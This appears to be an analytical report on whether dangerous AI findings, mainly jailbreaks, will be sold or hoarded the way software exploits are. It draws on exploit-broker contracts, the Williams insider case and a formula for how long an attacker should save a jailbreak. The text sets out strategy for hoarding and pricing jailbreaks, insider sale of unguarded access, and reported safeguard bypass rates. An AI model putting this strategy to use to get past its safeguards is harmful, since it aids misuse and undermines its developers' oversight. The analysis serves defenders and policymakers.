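# What the trade in software exploits suggests about withholding dangerous AI findings

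## How the exploit trade works and what counts as a dangerous AI finding

Most software contains flaws that its makers do not know about. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a flaw to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading the messages on someone else's phone. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed, or an exploit for such a flaw. People who find zero-days can report them or sell them. Firms called exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments and their contractors.

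Weaknesses in AI models could be treated in the same way. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and outsiders find prompts that get past the refusal. Researchers also sometimes discover that a model can do something seriously harmful. Some people expect finders to sell or hoard these findings like exploits. Critics reply that AI differs too much from ordinary software for such a market to form, and others think that governments and the companies building the models have the most to keep quiet about. All of them use the exploit trade as a comparison, and although that trade is secretive, there are enough documents about it to show how it works.

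### What a finder can do with a flaw

Miller (2007) worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years and then tried to sell two exploits, and *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* draws on that experience to describe the finder's position. Finders traditionally told a product's maker about a flaw privately and usually got an acknowledgment when the fix came out. Many makers now also offer outsiders a payment, called a bug bounty, for reporting flaws privately. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and has raised its top reward to $1.5 million, for an attack on its Titan M security chip that needs no action by the user, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Apple was offering $2 million for an exploit that needs no user action, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*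 (2025).

A finder can also publish the flaw. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, tells the maker first and goes public after a fixed interval, which will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Other finders publish without warning the maker. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, Poireault (2026) interviewed one who had released more than 30 exploits this way. A month earlier, someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse had released a Windows zero-day hours after Microsoft shipped a record 200 fixes. It was that person's seventh, according to *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026).

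The finder's remaining options are to sell the flaw to a broker or a criminal, use it, or keep it. A finder may keep a flaw without planning to. Miller found one in a common Linux program in the summer of 2005, but he and the NSA disputed whether the discovery was classified, and he got clearance only in July 2006. The flaw was still a zero-day when he put it up for sale after that.

In this report, withholding a finding means not telling the people who could fix the problem or guard against it, whether the finder sells the finding, uses it or does nothing with it. Publishing is therefore not withholding, although it can do more harm in the short run because attackers learn of the flaw on the same day as the maker.

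### Why buyers pay for secrecy

An exploit buyer wants a way into a system that nobody is defending. Miller observed that a zero-day can go from very valuable to almost worthless in an instant if the flaw is announced or patched. The seller can't control when this happens. Somebody else may find the same flaw independently (called rediscovery), or an unrelated update may break the exploit. Some brokers have paid directly for silence. In 2016, Exodus Intelligence offered a possible quarterly bonus to finders who shared a flaw with nobody else (Fortune, 2016).

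The best public record of how contracts handle the risk of a flaw being patched is the e-mail archive leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian seller of surveillance software. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* examines the archive. When the Russian freelancer Vitaliy Toropov sold the company two exploits for Adobe's Flash player, it agreed to pay roughly half the price up front and a quarter in each of the next two months, with the later payments due only if the flaw was still unpatched. The first exploit cost $45,000, in payments of $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000. The broker Netragard's contract set a 50/25/25 split for anything above $40,000, with a pro rata cut if a patch arrived before the last payment.

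These clauses mattered in practice. In April 2015 Toropov sold Hacking Team a third Flash exploit for $39,000. He wanted full payment at once, but the company insisted on instalments. Within a month a patch made the exploit useless, and Toropov replaced it for free. The seller therefore bears the risk of rediscovery for the first couple of months, after which it passes to the buyer. This can still be a very good deal for the buyer. The second Flash exploit, which cost $40,000 in January 2014, still worked when the archive leaked about eighteen months later.

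Exclusive sales help keep an exploit secret, because each additional customer who uses it gives victims another chance to notice it. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, but the premium varied widely. The broker Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use.

The other difficulty is trust. A seller who demonstrates an exploit may give it away, and a buyer who pays first may get something worthless; Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit. Miller ran into most of these problems. One government organisation offered $10,000 for his Linux exploit, and a second agreed to pay $80,000 if it worked against a particular version of Linux. Miller handed over the code for testing, waited more than two weeks, and grew nervous enough to publicly post a cryptographic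 fingerprint of it as proof that he had it first. He settled for $50,000. For his other exploit, which used a PowerPoint flaw that an acquaintance had found, he received offers as low as $5,000 before agreeing to $12,000. That deal collapsed when Miller learned that Microsoft had already issued a patch, 24 days after the discovery. Finding a buyer is probably easier now than it was in 2007, because brokers advertise, but a patch issued during a sale is still just as ruinous.

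### Advertised prices and money received

Brokers kept their price lists private for years, until Zerodium, which the exploit merchant Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015, publicly offered $1 million for a way into Apple's iOS 9 (Fortune, 2015). Crowdfense followed in 2017 and the Russian firm Operation Zero in 2021. Crowdfense's top advertised price was $3 million in 2019 and has since reached $9 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. AI has recently unsettled the trade. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) reports that the number of reported flaws in almost every major operating system rose steeply over the past year, and warns that parts of the market could swing quickly between glut and shortage.

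The prices on these lists are offers, not records of sales. The highest price is for the hardest item, usually a chain of exploits that takes over a phone remotely without any action by its owner. Sellers' asking prices are no better a guide to what buyers pay. In Hacking Team's correspondence, an Adobe Reader exploit priced at $100,000 sold for $80,500. The price of a Windows exploit dropped from $150,000 to $95,000, and the company seems never to have bought it.

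The case of Peter Williams allows a rare comparison between a broker's advertisement, its contracts and its payments. Williams, an Australian, became general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US government and selected allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them under a false name to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. In September 2023, during this period, Operation Zero advertised between $200,000 and $20 million for exploits against iPhones and Android phones, for an end user in "a non-NATO country" (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* compared this with public maximums of $2.5 million at Zerodium and $3 million at Crowdfense.

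Williams's contracts were for less. The first, in April 2022, was for about $240,000, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. One from December 2023 promised $2 million, which the court papers described as consistent with the prices the broker advertised that September, so the advertised prices had some basis in real deals. The last, in June 2025, promised $500,000, with $300,000 due at once and two later payments of $100,000. The contracts generally followed the Hacking Team pattern, with a first payment once the buyer had confirmed that the code worked and further payments if it kept working.

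Reports of the case give several totals, and they measure different things.

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $20 million | The most that the broker advertised for a phone exploit chain |
| About $4 million | What all the contracts together promised over time |
| $1.3 million | What Williams received |
| $35 million | Williams's estimate of his employer's loss on two of the eight tools |
| $11.3 million | The restitution that he has to pay |

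The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the two most important figures: Williams had contracts worth up to $4 million and received $1.3 million. Accounts that use one figure without the other cause confusion. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* opens with "millions of dollars" and gives $1.3 million further down. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, an FBI official speaks of Williams "reselling $35 million of cyber trade secrets". The $35 million is an estimate of the victim's loss, though the wording makes it sound like a sale price. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* traces that estimate to Williams's interview with the FBI.

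The $1.3 million total works out to about $160,000 per exploit for the eight exploits, a third of what the contracts promised and under 1% of the advertised maximum. The comparison with the maximum is a bit unfair to the broker, because prosecutors never said what the eight items were and at least some may have been components of larger tools. The FBI also confronted Williams in August 2025, before his last instalment was due. Even so, if the Justice Department's total is right, he cannot have collected the $2 million contract in full.

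The judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reported that a later judgment added $10 million in restitution to the $1.3 million already agreed. On the day of the sentence, 24 February 2026, the US Treasury's sanctions office blocked the US assets of Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a second broker, and generally barred Americans from dealing with them (OFAC, 2026). A seller loses control of an exploit at the first sale. Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user by the time of the sanctions, according to Treasury statements that Hansen quoted for the trade outlet MeriTalk. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) recounts that Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, and that he went on selling.

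### The finder's choice as an inequality

A finder who is weighing a report to the maker against a sale should report the flaw if

B + R > pS − L − M

B is the bounty, and R is what credit for the discovery is worth to the finder. S is the price in the sale contract, and p is the share of it that the finder can expect to collect, given that the exploit may fail the buyer's test, a patch may come out, or the buyer may not pay. L is the probability of legal trouble times its cost. M is the moral cost, measured as the sum that would just compensate the finder for contributing to whatever the buyer does.

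Some invented numbers show how it works. The maker of a browser offers a bounty of $50,000, and the finder values the credit at $20,000, so a report is worth $70,000. A broker offers $200,000, half on acceptance and a quarter after each of the next two months. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the exploit passes the test and the buyer pays honestly. Suppose also that the flaw has a 90% chance of lasting one month and an 80% chance of lasting two. The expected payment is then

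0.8 × ($100,000 + 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.8 × $50,000) = $148,000

which makes p equal to 0.74. A 5% chance of legal trouble costing $600,000 takes off $30,000, and the finder puts the moral cost at $40,000. The sale is worth $78,000, and the finder sells.

The choice between selling and reporting is close, though. A bounty of $60,000, less than a third of the broker's price, would have led the finder to report, as would a rise in the chance of legal trouble from 5% to 7%. A maker therefore only has to match what remains of a broker's offer after the deductions, which for many finders is much less than the full price.

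How much less depends on the person. M may be close to zero for someone who regards the buyer as a friendly government, and high enough to rule out a sale for someone who pictures a dissident's phone. The Williams case is useful evidence on S and p but not on L, because he was stealing from his employer. A researcher who sells their own discovery to a lawful buyer runs a much smaller legal risk. The inequality also leaves out the finder who would rather use the flaw or keep it. For that person, the right-hand side is the value to them of using or keeping the flaw, minus L and M.

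### Three kinds of dangerous AI finding

"Dangerous AI finding" covers jailbreaks, other model vulnerabilities and dangerous-capability findings. These differ in who could fix the problem and who would want to buy them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a tutoring model might be meant to give hints but never finished answers, and a pupil might find a wording that makes it solve one algebra problem. If the same wording produced finished answers in every subject, it would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. The model's maker can respond by retraining the model or by adjusting its safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Neither response helps with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, because the maker can't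 monitor its use or recall it. Some AI companies offer bounties for jailbreaks, but people who want the blocked answers, or want to sell access to them, might also pay for one.

Other model vulnerabilities are flaws that let an outsider misuse a model or the product around it without having to overcome a refusal. In a harmless case, a mail assistant might treat a sentence in an incoming message as an order from its owner and sign every later reply "Happy birthday". Either the model's maker or the company that built the mail product could fix this, and each may think it is the other's job. The same flaw might also let a stranger have the mailbox forwarded to them. Exploit brokers' customers already pay for access to other people's mail, so they are possible buyers.

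A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can do something seriously harmful, whether or not its safeguards hold. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW used a publicly available model to help build an exploit in six days. The exploit combined three Chrome flaws and could run code on a Windows computer. Google has since fixed all three flaws, which protects Chrome users from that exploit but doesn't make the model any less capable. Only the model's maker can address the capability, by restricting access or adding safeguards, while everyone else can at best prepare.

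It is much less clear who would pay for a finding of this kind. Anyone with access to the model can rediscover it, and someone who wants to profit from the capability may earn more by using the model than by selling the finding. The most likely buyers are those who gain from knowing early, such as the maker, its competitors, or a government deciding whether to restrict the model or use it. Often the maker will find the capability first, in tests before release. In that case there is no outside finder to pay, and withholding means not publishing a test result.

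## The case that dangerous AI findings will be sold or hoarded like exploits

The case for expecting an exploit-style trade is strongest for jailbreaks. Their price should rise as better safeguards make working jailbreaks harder to find and more capable models let attackers do more with them. A jailbreak keeps its value only while the developer doesn't know about it, so whoever has one has a reason to keep it secret. A finder who can get little for reporting it will sell it or hold on to it until a better model comes out.

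The argument needs all of these steps. If safeguards stay weak, for instance, nobody has to buy a jailbreak, because anyone can find one.

### Phones got harder to attack and exploit prices rose

Phone exploits are the best precedent for the claim about scarcity. Apple and Google have spent years adding protections that each block a whole class of attack. Apple's Lockdown Mode, for example, stopped a 2022 attack by the spyware company NSO. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) puts advertised prices for complete phone exploits at two to three times their 2019 level. By 2024 Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one. Apple has also raised its top bounty, which Ellis takes as a sign that attacks now cost more to build.

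More buyers would also push prices up, so hardening may not explain the whole rise. Ellis himself calls US-China rivalry the dominant force in this market. But the trade clearly survived the hardening, and customers paid for attackers' higher costs. Google's analysts found that zero-day use against phones roughly halved in 2024, but across all products they counted 90 zero-days in real attacks in 2025, up from 75 the year before. In 2025, for the first time, commercial surveillance companies used more of them than state hacking groups did.

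There are signs of the same thing happening with jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took the speaker's team over seven hours to break, and calls this real progress. The team had still broken every model it tried. These are roughly the conditions a market needs, because jailbreaks can still be found but take enough work that people might pay for one instead of finding their own.

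The speaker also credits the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to models getting smarter. If that's right, jailbreaks will be scarcer for some models than for others. Those for the best-defended models could become expensive while those for other models stay free.

### A stronger model makes the same jailbreak worth more

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for its hardest network so far, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

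AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show roughly what a very good jailbreak would unlock. Such a jailbreak would not have let an attacker break into a network like this one with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same jailbreak might with GPT-6 Astra. This assumes that it works on both models and removes the safeguards as completely as AISI did. A simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one with people watching it. Still, someone who had found such a jailbreak in the GPT-5.6 era would have done better to save it for a later model.

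### How long an attacker should wait

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) turns this choice into a formula. "Burning" a jailbreak means using it and thereby giving it away. Suppose that the jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that its chance of still working halves every h months. Suppose also that AI capability doubles every t months, and that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. An attacker who could make $100 with the jailbreak today could make $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting d months is

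V(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it's worth if it does. The attacker should wait as long as the second is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the first is shrinking. The first shrinks at a rate of ln 2/h a month, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The second grows at a rate of 1/(t + d) a month, which slows down over time because every month adds the same amount to a larger total. Setting the two rates equal (or the derivative of V to zero) gives the best delay:

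d = h/ln 2 − t

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

The essay takes t to be 4.3 months, a figure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a working jailbreak initially gains about 23% in value a month. A jailbreak with a half-life of 3 months also loses about 23% a month, so waiting gains almost nothing. One with a half-life of 12 months loses under 6% a month, and the best delay is 13 months.

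| Half-life | Best delay | Chance that it still works by then | Expected value (use today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row assumes that jailbreaks last as long as software zero-days, for which the essay cites a median survival of about five years. The resulting wait of nearly seven years is not a plan to take literally, but it shows how much the waiting time depends on the half-life.

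Waiting has a positive expected gain only if a jailbreak's half-life is longer than t × ln 2, or about 3 months. Just above that point the gain is tiny. Even at a half-life of 6 months, the attacker gives up four months and takes a 40% risk of ending up with nothing, for an expected gain of 22%. By this formula, attackers have a strong reason to hoard only jailbreaks that last most of a year or longer.

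### Faster AI progress lowers the break-even point

The 4.3-month doubling time is from January 2026, and other estimates differ. The same data give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. For hacking, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.7 months as of February 2026 and reports that two later models substantially exceeded this trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a slower 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

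Progress has probably sped up since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this on a capability index rather than time horizons, so halving the 4.3 months to reflect the speed-up gives only a rough guess.

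| Doubling time | Break-even half-life | Best delay at a half-life of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, hacking) | 4.0 months | 11.6 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking) | 3.3 months | 12.6 months |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 3.0 months | 13.0 months |
| 2.9 months (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 months | 14.4 months |
| 2.15 months (4.3 halved) | 1.5 months | 15.2 months |

Using a newer doubling time therefore changes whether an attacker has reason to save a short-lived jailbreak, but makes little difference for one that lasts a year. At the fastest speed considered here, an attacker would have some reason to save a jailbreak with a half-life of only two months.

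The measurements hold up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, which would shift the break-even point by about nine days. The measurements are less reliable for newer models, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks behind the 4.3-month figure, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

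A bigger worry is that when a model's result on a benchmark doubles, its value to a criminal may not come close to doubling. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with figures on real work inside AI companies. The projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The formula depends on growth, not the starting level, so that gap alone would not matter here. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If a model's usefulness to an attacker doubled only once a year, the break-even half-life would be over 8 months. Holding a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life would then gain the attacker only about 6%, so there would be little reason to hold it.

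### Observed attacks may be the weaker ones

If some attackers reason this way, the jailbreaks that developers see in use are a biased sample, because these attackers use the fragile ones at once and save the durable ones. A developer that sees only weak attacks might conclude that its safeguards are strong when attackers are waiting for its next model. It might also underestimate how long jailbreaks last, because it has mostly seen short-lived ones.

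*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* adds a second group who would be missing from the sample. Some skilled attackers may not bother with jailbreaks today because current models are too weak to help them. They have no jailbreaks saved up, but could produce strong ones fairly quickly once a model was worth the effort.

The essay's author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example. The claim is an inference from three observations: safeguards at some developers take more work to break than they used to, newer models can do more once the safeguards are off, and buyers of software exploits pay for secrecy.

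The inference is also hard to test, because a lack of strong attacks could mean either that safeguards work or that attackers are waiting. A burst of strong attacks soon after a major release would be better evidence, if the jailbreaks used also worked on older models. A leak could also settle the question, just as the Hacking Team archive revealed some of the prices and contracts in the exploit trade.

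### Where the formula is too simple

According to the essay, value might not grow linearly. If it instead compounds, doubling every t months, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once when its half-life is shorter than the doubling time and otherwise wait forever. The break-even half-life rises from 3 months to 4.3 because compounding growth starts out slower than linear growth.

In practice an attacker would stop waiting once the model was good enough for the job. Someone who wants one company's customer records gains little from a model that could also rob a bank. The AISI results suggest that a jailbreak's value can rise suddenly, with one model failing every attempt at a task and a later one succeeding every time. An attacker who needs such a task done loses nothing by waiting for the later model, because the jailbreak is useless to them until then.

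A jailbreak's value probably also falls in sudden drops. Ellis points out that the target's patching schedule determines how a software exploit loses value. A jailbreak may be most likely to stop working when a new model is released, which is exactly when the attacker hopes to profit from it. If the next model would double the jailbreak's value, waiting is worthwhile only if the jailbreak has a better than even chance of surviving the release. A developer that rebuilds its safeguards for every major release could therefore make hoarding pointless, even if it fixed little in between. Developers don't always manage this, and according to the essay, very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models.

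The formula also assumes that storage costs nothing. For well-defended software, Ellis estimates that within 12 to 18 months, the cost of keeping an exploit working exceeds the cost of finding and building it. A jailbreak may need less upkeep, but its owner still has to test it occasionally, and if the model runs on the developer's servers, each test gives the developer a chance to detect it.

Another simplification is that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. Suppose an attacker could use it today for a value of 1 and, if nobody noticed, again in 13 months for an expected value of 1.9. Waiting would then be better only if using it today had more than a 53% chance (1 divided by 1.9) of giving the jailbreak away. Careful, limited use will often be better than waiting. Ellis describes Chinese hacking groups that go further. Elite teams use an exploit first, then pass it to less skilled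 teams, often after victims have detected it. If attackers did the same with jailbreaks, developers would be able to see much more of their activity.

Finally, the attacker must be able to wait. Someone short of money or worried about arrest values a payment next month less than one today. If that discount is 10% a month, the best delay for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life drops from 13 months to 2.

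### Sellers want the money now

That last point matters most for predicting who would hoard. A lone finder with one jailbreak needs income and may have no good way to profit from using it. If they hold it for 13 months, there is a 53% chance that it becomes worthless. A buyer with five jailbreaks has about a 96% chance that at least one still works after 13 months if they fail independently, though a single improvement to a safeguard classifier could stop all five. A buyer that is a government or a large criminal group can also wait longer.

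So people who find dangerous AI results will probably sell them to buyers who hoard them, as in the exploit trade. Hacking Team paid its main Flash supplier over about two months. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, who founded the brokerage Q-recon, described slower terms in 2019. The seller got a share once the exploit had passed a check of about 14 days, and the rest over three to six months. Under either arrangement the seller is fully paid within about half a year, while the buyer can keep the exploit unused for as long as it works.

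Hoarding may also raise the price a buyer will pay, which is S in the previous section's inequality and the amount a bounty has to compete with. A buyer who plans to hold a jailbreak for a stronger model may pay more than it is worth to anybody today. If using it now would bring in $50,000, a buyer who expected to get 1.9 times as much by waiting could offer up to $95,000, before counting other costs. A finder who sold at that price would collect the gain from hoarding without having to hold the jailbreak. A developer that set its bounty by the damage the jailbreak could do on its current model would then be offering too little.

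The finder still has to reach such a buyer. Mark Dowd, who ran a company that sold exploits to governments, told an interviewer that the company rarely met new customers and accepted introductions only from existing customers it trusted. If patient buyers of jailbreaks are as careful, an unknown finder may never hear from them, and would then have to take the bounty, sell to a less patient buyer or keep the jailbreak.

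### Insiders already have what outsiders must find

Company insiders don't need to discover a jailbreak themselves, as the outsiders discussed so far do. If a company takes private reports of jailbreaks, it has staff who read them before anyone has fixed the problem. Some staff and contracted testers also use models with the safeguards switched off, as AISI's testers did with GPT-6 Astra. While it lasts, that access is better than any jailbreak because there are no safeguards to bypass.

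Outside assessors can hold valuable secrets other than jailbreaks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR non-public evidence about its research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Somebody would presumably pay for that evidence, and for early findings about dangerous capabilities, which staff and testers see before the public does.

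The Williams case, the software precedent for insider sales, shows that a senior person at a security company may sell exploits for money. But it gives little evidence of how often this happens, and it involved finished tools with an established buyer. Someone who leaked a jailbreak report would have to find a buyer before the company fixed the problem, and sharing access to an unguarded model would risk leaving a record of every request.

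Insiders would have another advantage over the attacker in the timing model, who has to guess both h and t. They may know when the next model is due, how capable it is and whether its safeguards already stop a particular jailbreak. They could then sell the jailbreaks that are about to stop working and keep those that will still work on the next model.

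## The case that AI differs too much for an exploit-style market to form

Someone who wants a jailbreak nearly always has an alternative, whereas someone who buys a phone exploit usually has no other way into the phone. Criminals can download a free model that refuses very little, and many governments can get a less restricted model by signing a contract with its developer. A jailbreak is also awkward to sell, because nobody can test it without sending it to the company that would want to fix it, and the answers it produces may be worse than the model's normal ones. On this view, jailbreaks can be useful but still sell for too little, and with too much risk, to support a trade like the one in exploits.

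### Free models cap the price

An attacker wants a jailbreak in order to make a model do a particular task. If an open-weight model can do the same task, the jailbreak is worth nothing to that attacker, however hard it was to find. The attacker should pay only for a jailbreak that makes a closed model do something the best open-weight model can't, and only until open-weight models catch up.

Some models that anyone can download are already good at hacking. The strongest is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released under a permissive licence. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer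 and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an outside group, the non-profit SaferAI, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

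In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the closed models' lead in cybersecurity at six to seven months, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, explains. The estimate comes from an index that combines hacking benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Other measurements are in the same range. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. On general benchmarks the lag is shorter, at 93 days for the best open-weight model in early December, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

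The most that an attacker should pay for a jailbreak is then

(extra monthly profit × months of lead) − access costs

To take an invented example, suppose a criminal group makes $30,000 a month with a free model and would make $50,000 with a jailbroken frontier model, so the extra profit is $20,000 a month. Free models catch up after 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch's range. Using the closed model costs the group an extra $2,000 a month in fees and replacements for banned accounts. (Closed models do tend to cost more. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.) The ceiling is

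($20,000 × 6.5) − ($2,000 × 6.5) = $117,000

A group that buys four months after the closed model's release gets only 2.5 months of lead and should pay at most $45,000. The frontier model would have to earn its user over $300,000 a month more than the free one to justify a price of $2 million, the amount promised in one of Peter Williams's contracts with Operation Zero.

The extra profit may also be small in practice. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he argues, there was little public evidence of much change. A working exploit is only one step in an attack. With the Firefox exploits, for example, the attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.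 After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. If he is right, a somewhat better model adds little to a criminal's income, because criminals are held back by something other than the model.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects free models to help criminals much more, by speeding up many parts of their work at once. That would not help anyone selling jailbreaks, because the criminals Saxe describes run the model privately and don't need one.

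### Each new release renews the lead

The obvious reply is that the leading models keep improving while the free models catch up. By the time GLM-5.3 reached 160 on Epoch's index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's general index, up from a top score of 169 a month earlier (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch estimated the free models' general lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), so they aren't obviously closing in. AISI did find that the lag in cybersecurity narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but that was before GLM-5.3 and on different tests from Epoch's.

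Models released a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it matched one released only four months earlier.

If a jailbreak still works on the next closed model, its owner keeps earning the extra profit until the jailbreak fails. The table continues the invented example, showing profit after access costs and allowing for the chance that the jailbreak stops working along the way.

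| Half-life of the jailbreak | Ceiling if it works on one model only | Ceiling if it carries over to every new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $61,000 | $78,000 |
| 12 months | $98,000 | $312,000 |

The renewal hardly matters for a short-lived jailbreak, which will probably stop working before the free models catch up, but it more than triples the price ceiling for one that lasts a year. Free models therefore cap the price of most jailbreaks, but the cap is weakest for the durable ones that carry over between models. Under the timing model in the previous section, those are also the ones worth hoarding.

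The calculation also applies only to buyers who want a monthly profit. A spy agency that wants to get into a particular network this month may pay a great deal for a short lead.

### Governments can often sign a contract instead

Governments and their contractors are the best customers of the exploit trade, and they buy from brokers partly because Apple won't sell them a way into an iPhone. AI developers, by contrast, supply less restricted versions of their models to customers they approve.

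Anthropic released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, in which approved defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By August OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, had two tiers, Blue and Red, and a model that complied with most requests for authorised vulnerability research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November OpenAI added a stronger model, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real. Both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

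Governments can be customers too. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to help it defend civilian infrastructure. The same month the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. A jailbreak seller approaching one of these organisations would compete with a developer that subsidises the customer's access. Vetted access also comes with technical support, and it doesn't stop working when the developer updates a safeguard classifier.

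Vetted access is a less complete substitute when a government wants to attack. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that its users set, and monitors for misuse. An agency that used it to break into a foreign ministry would be showing an American company what it was doing. Vetted access is probably a better substitute in the earlier stages, since finding a flaw looks much the same whether the finder means to fix it or use it. For the attack itself, an agency that cares about secrecy might prefer running an open-weight model on its own computers to using a contract or a jailbreak.

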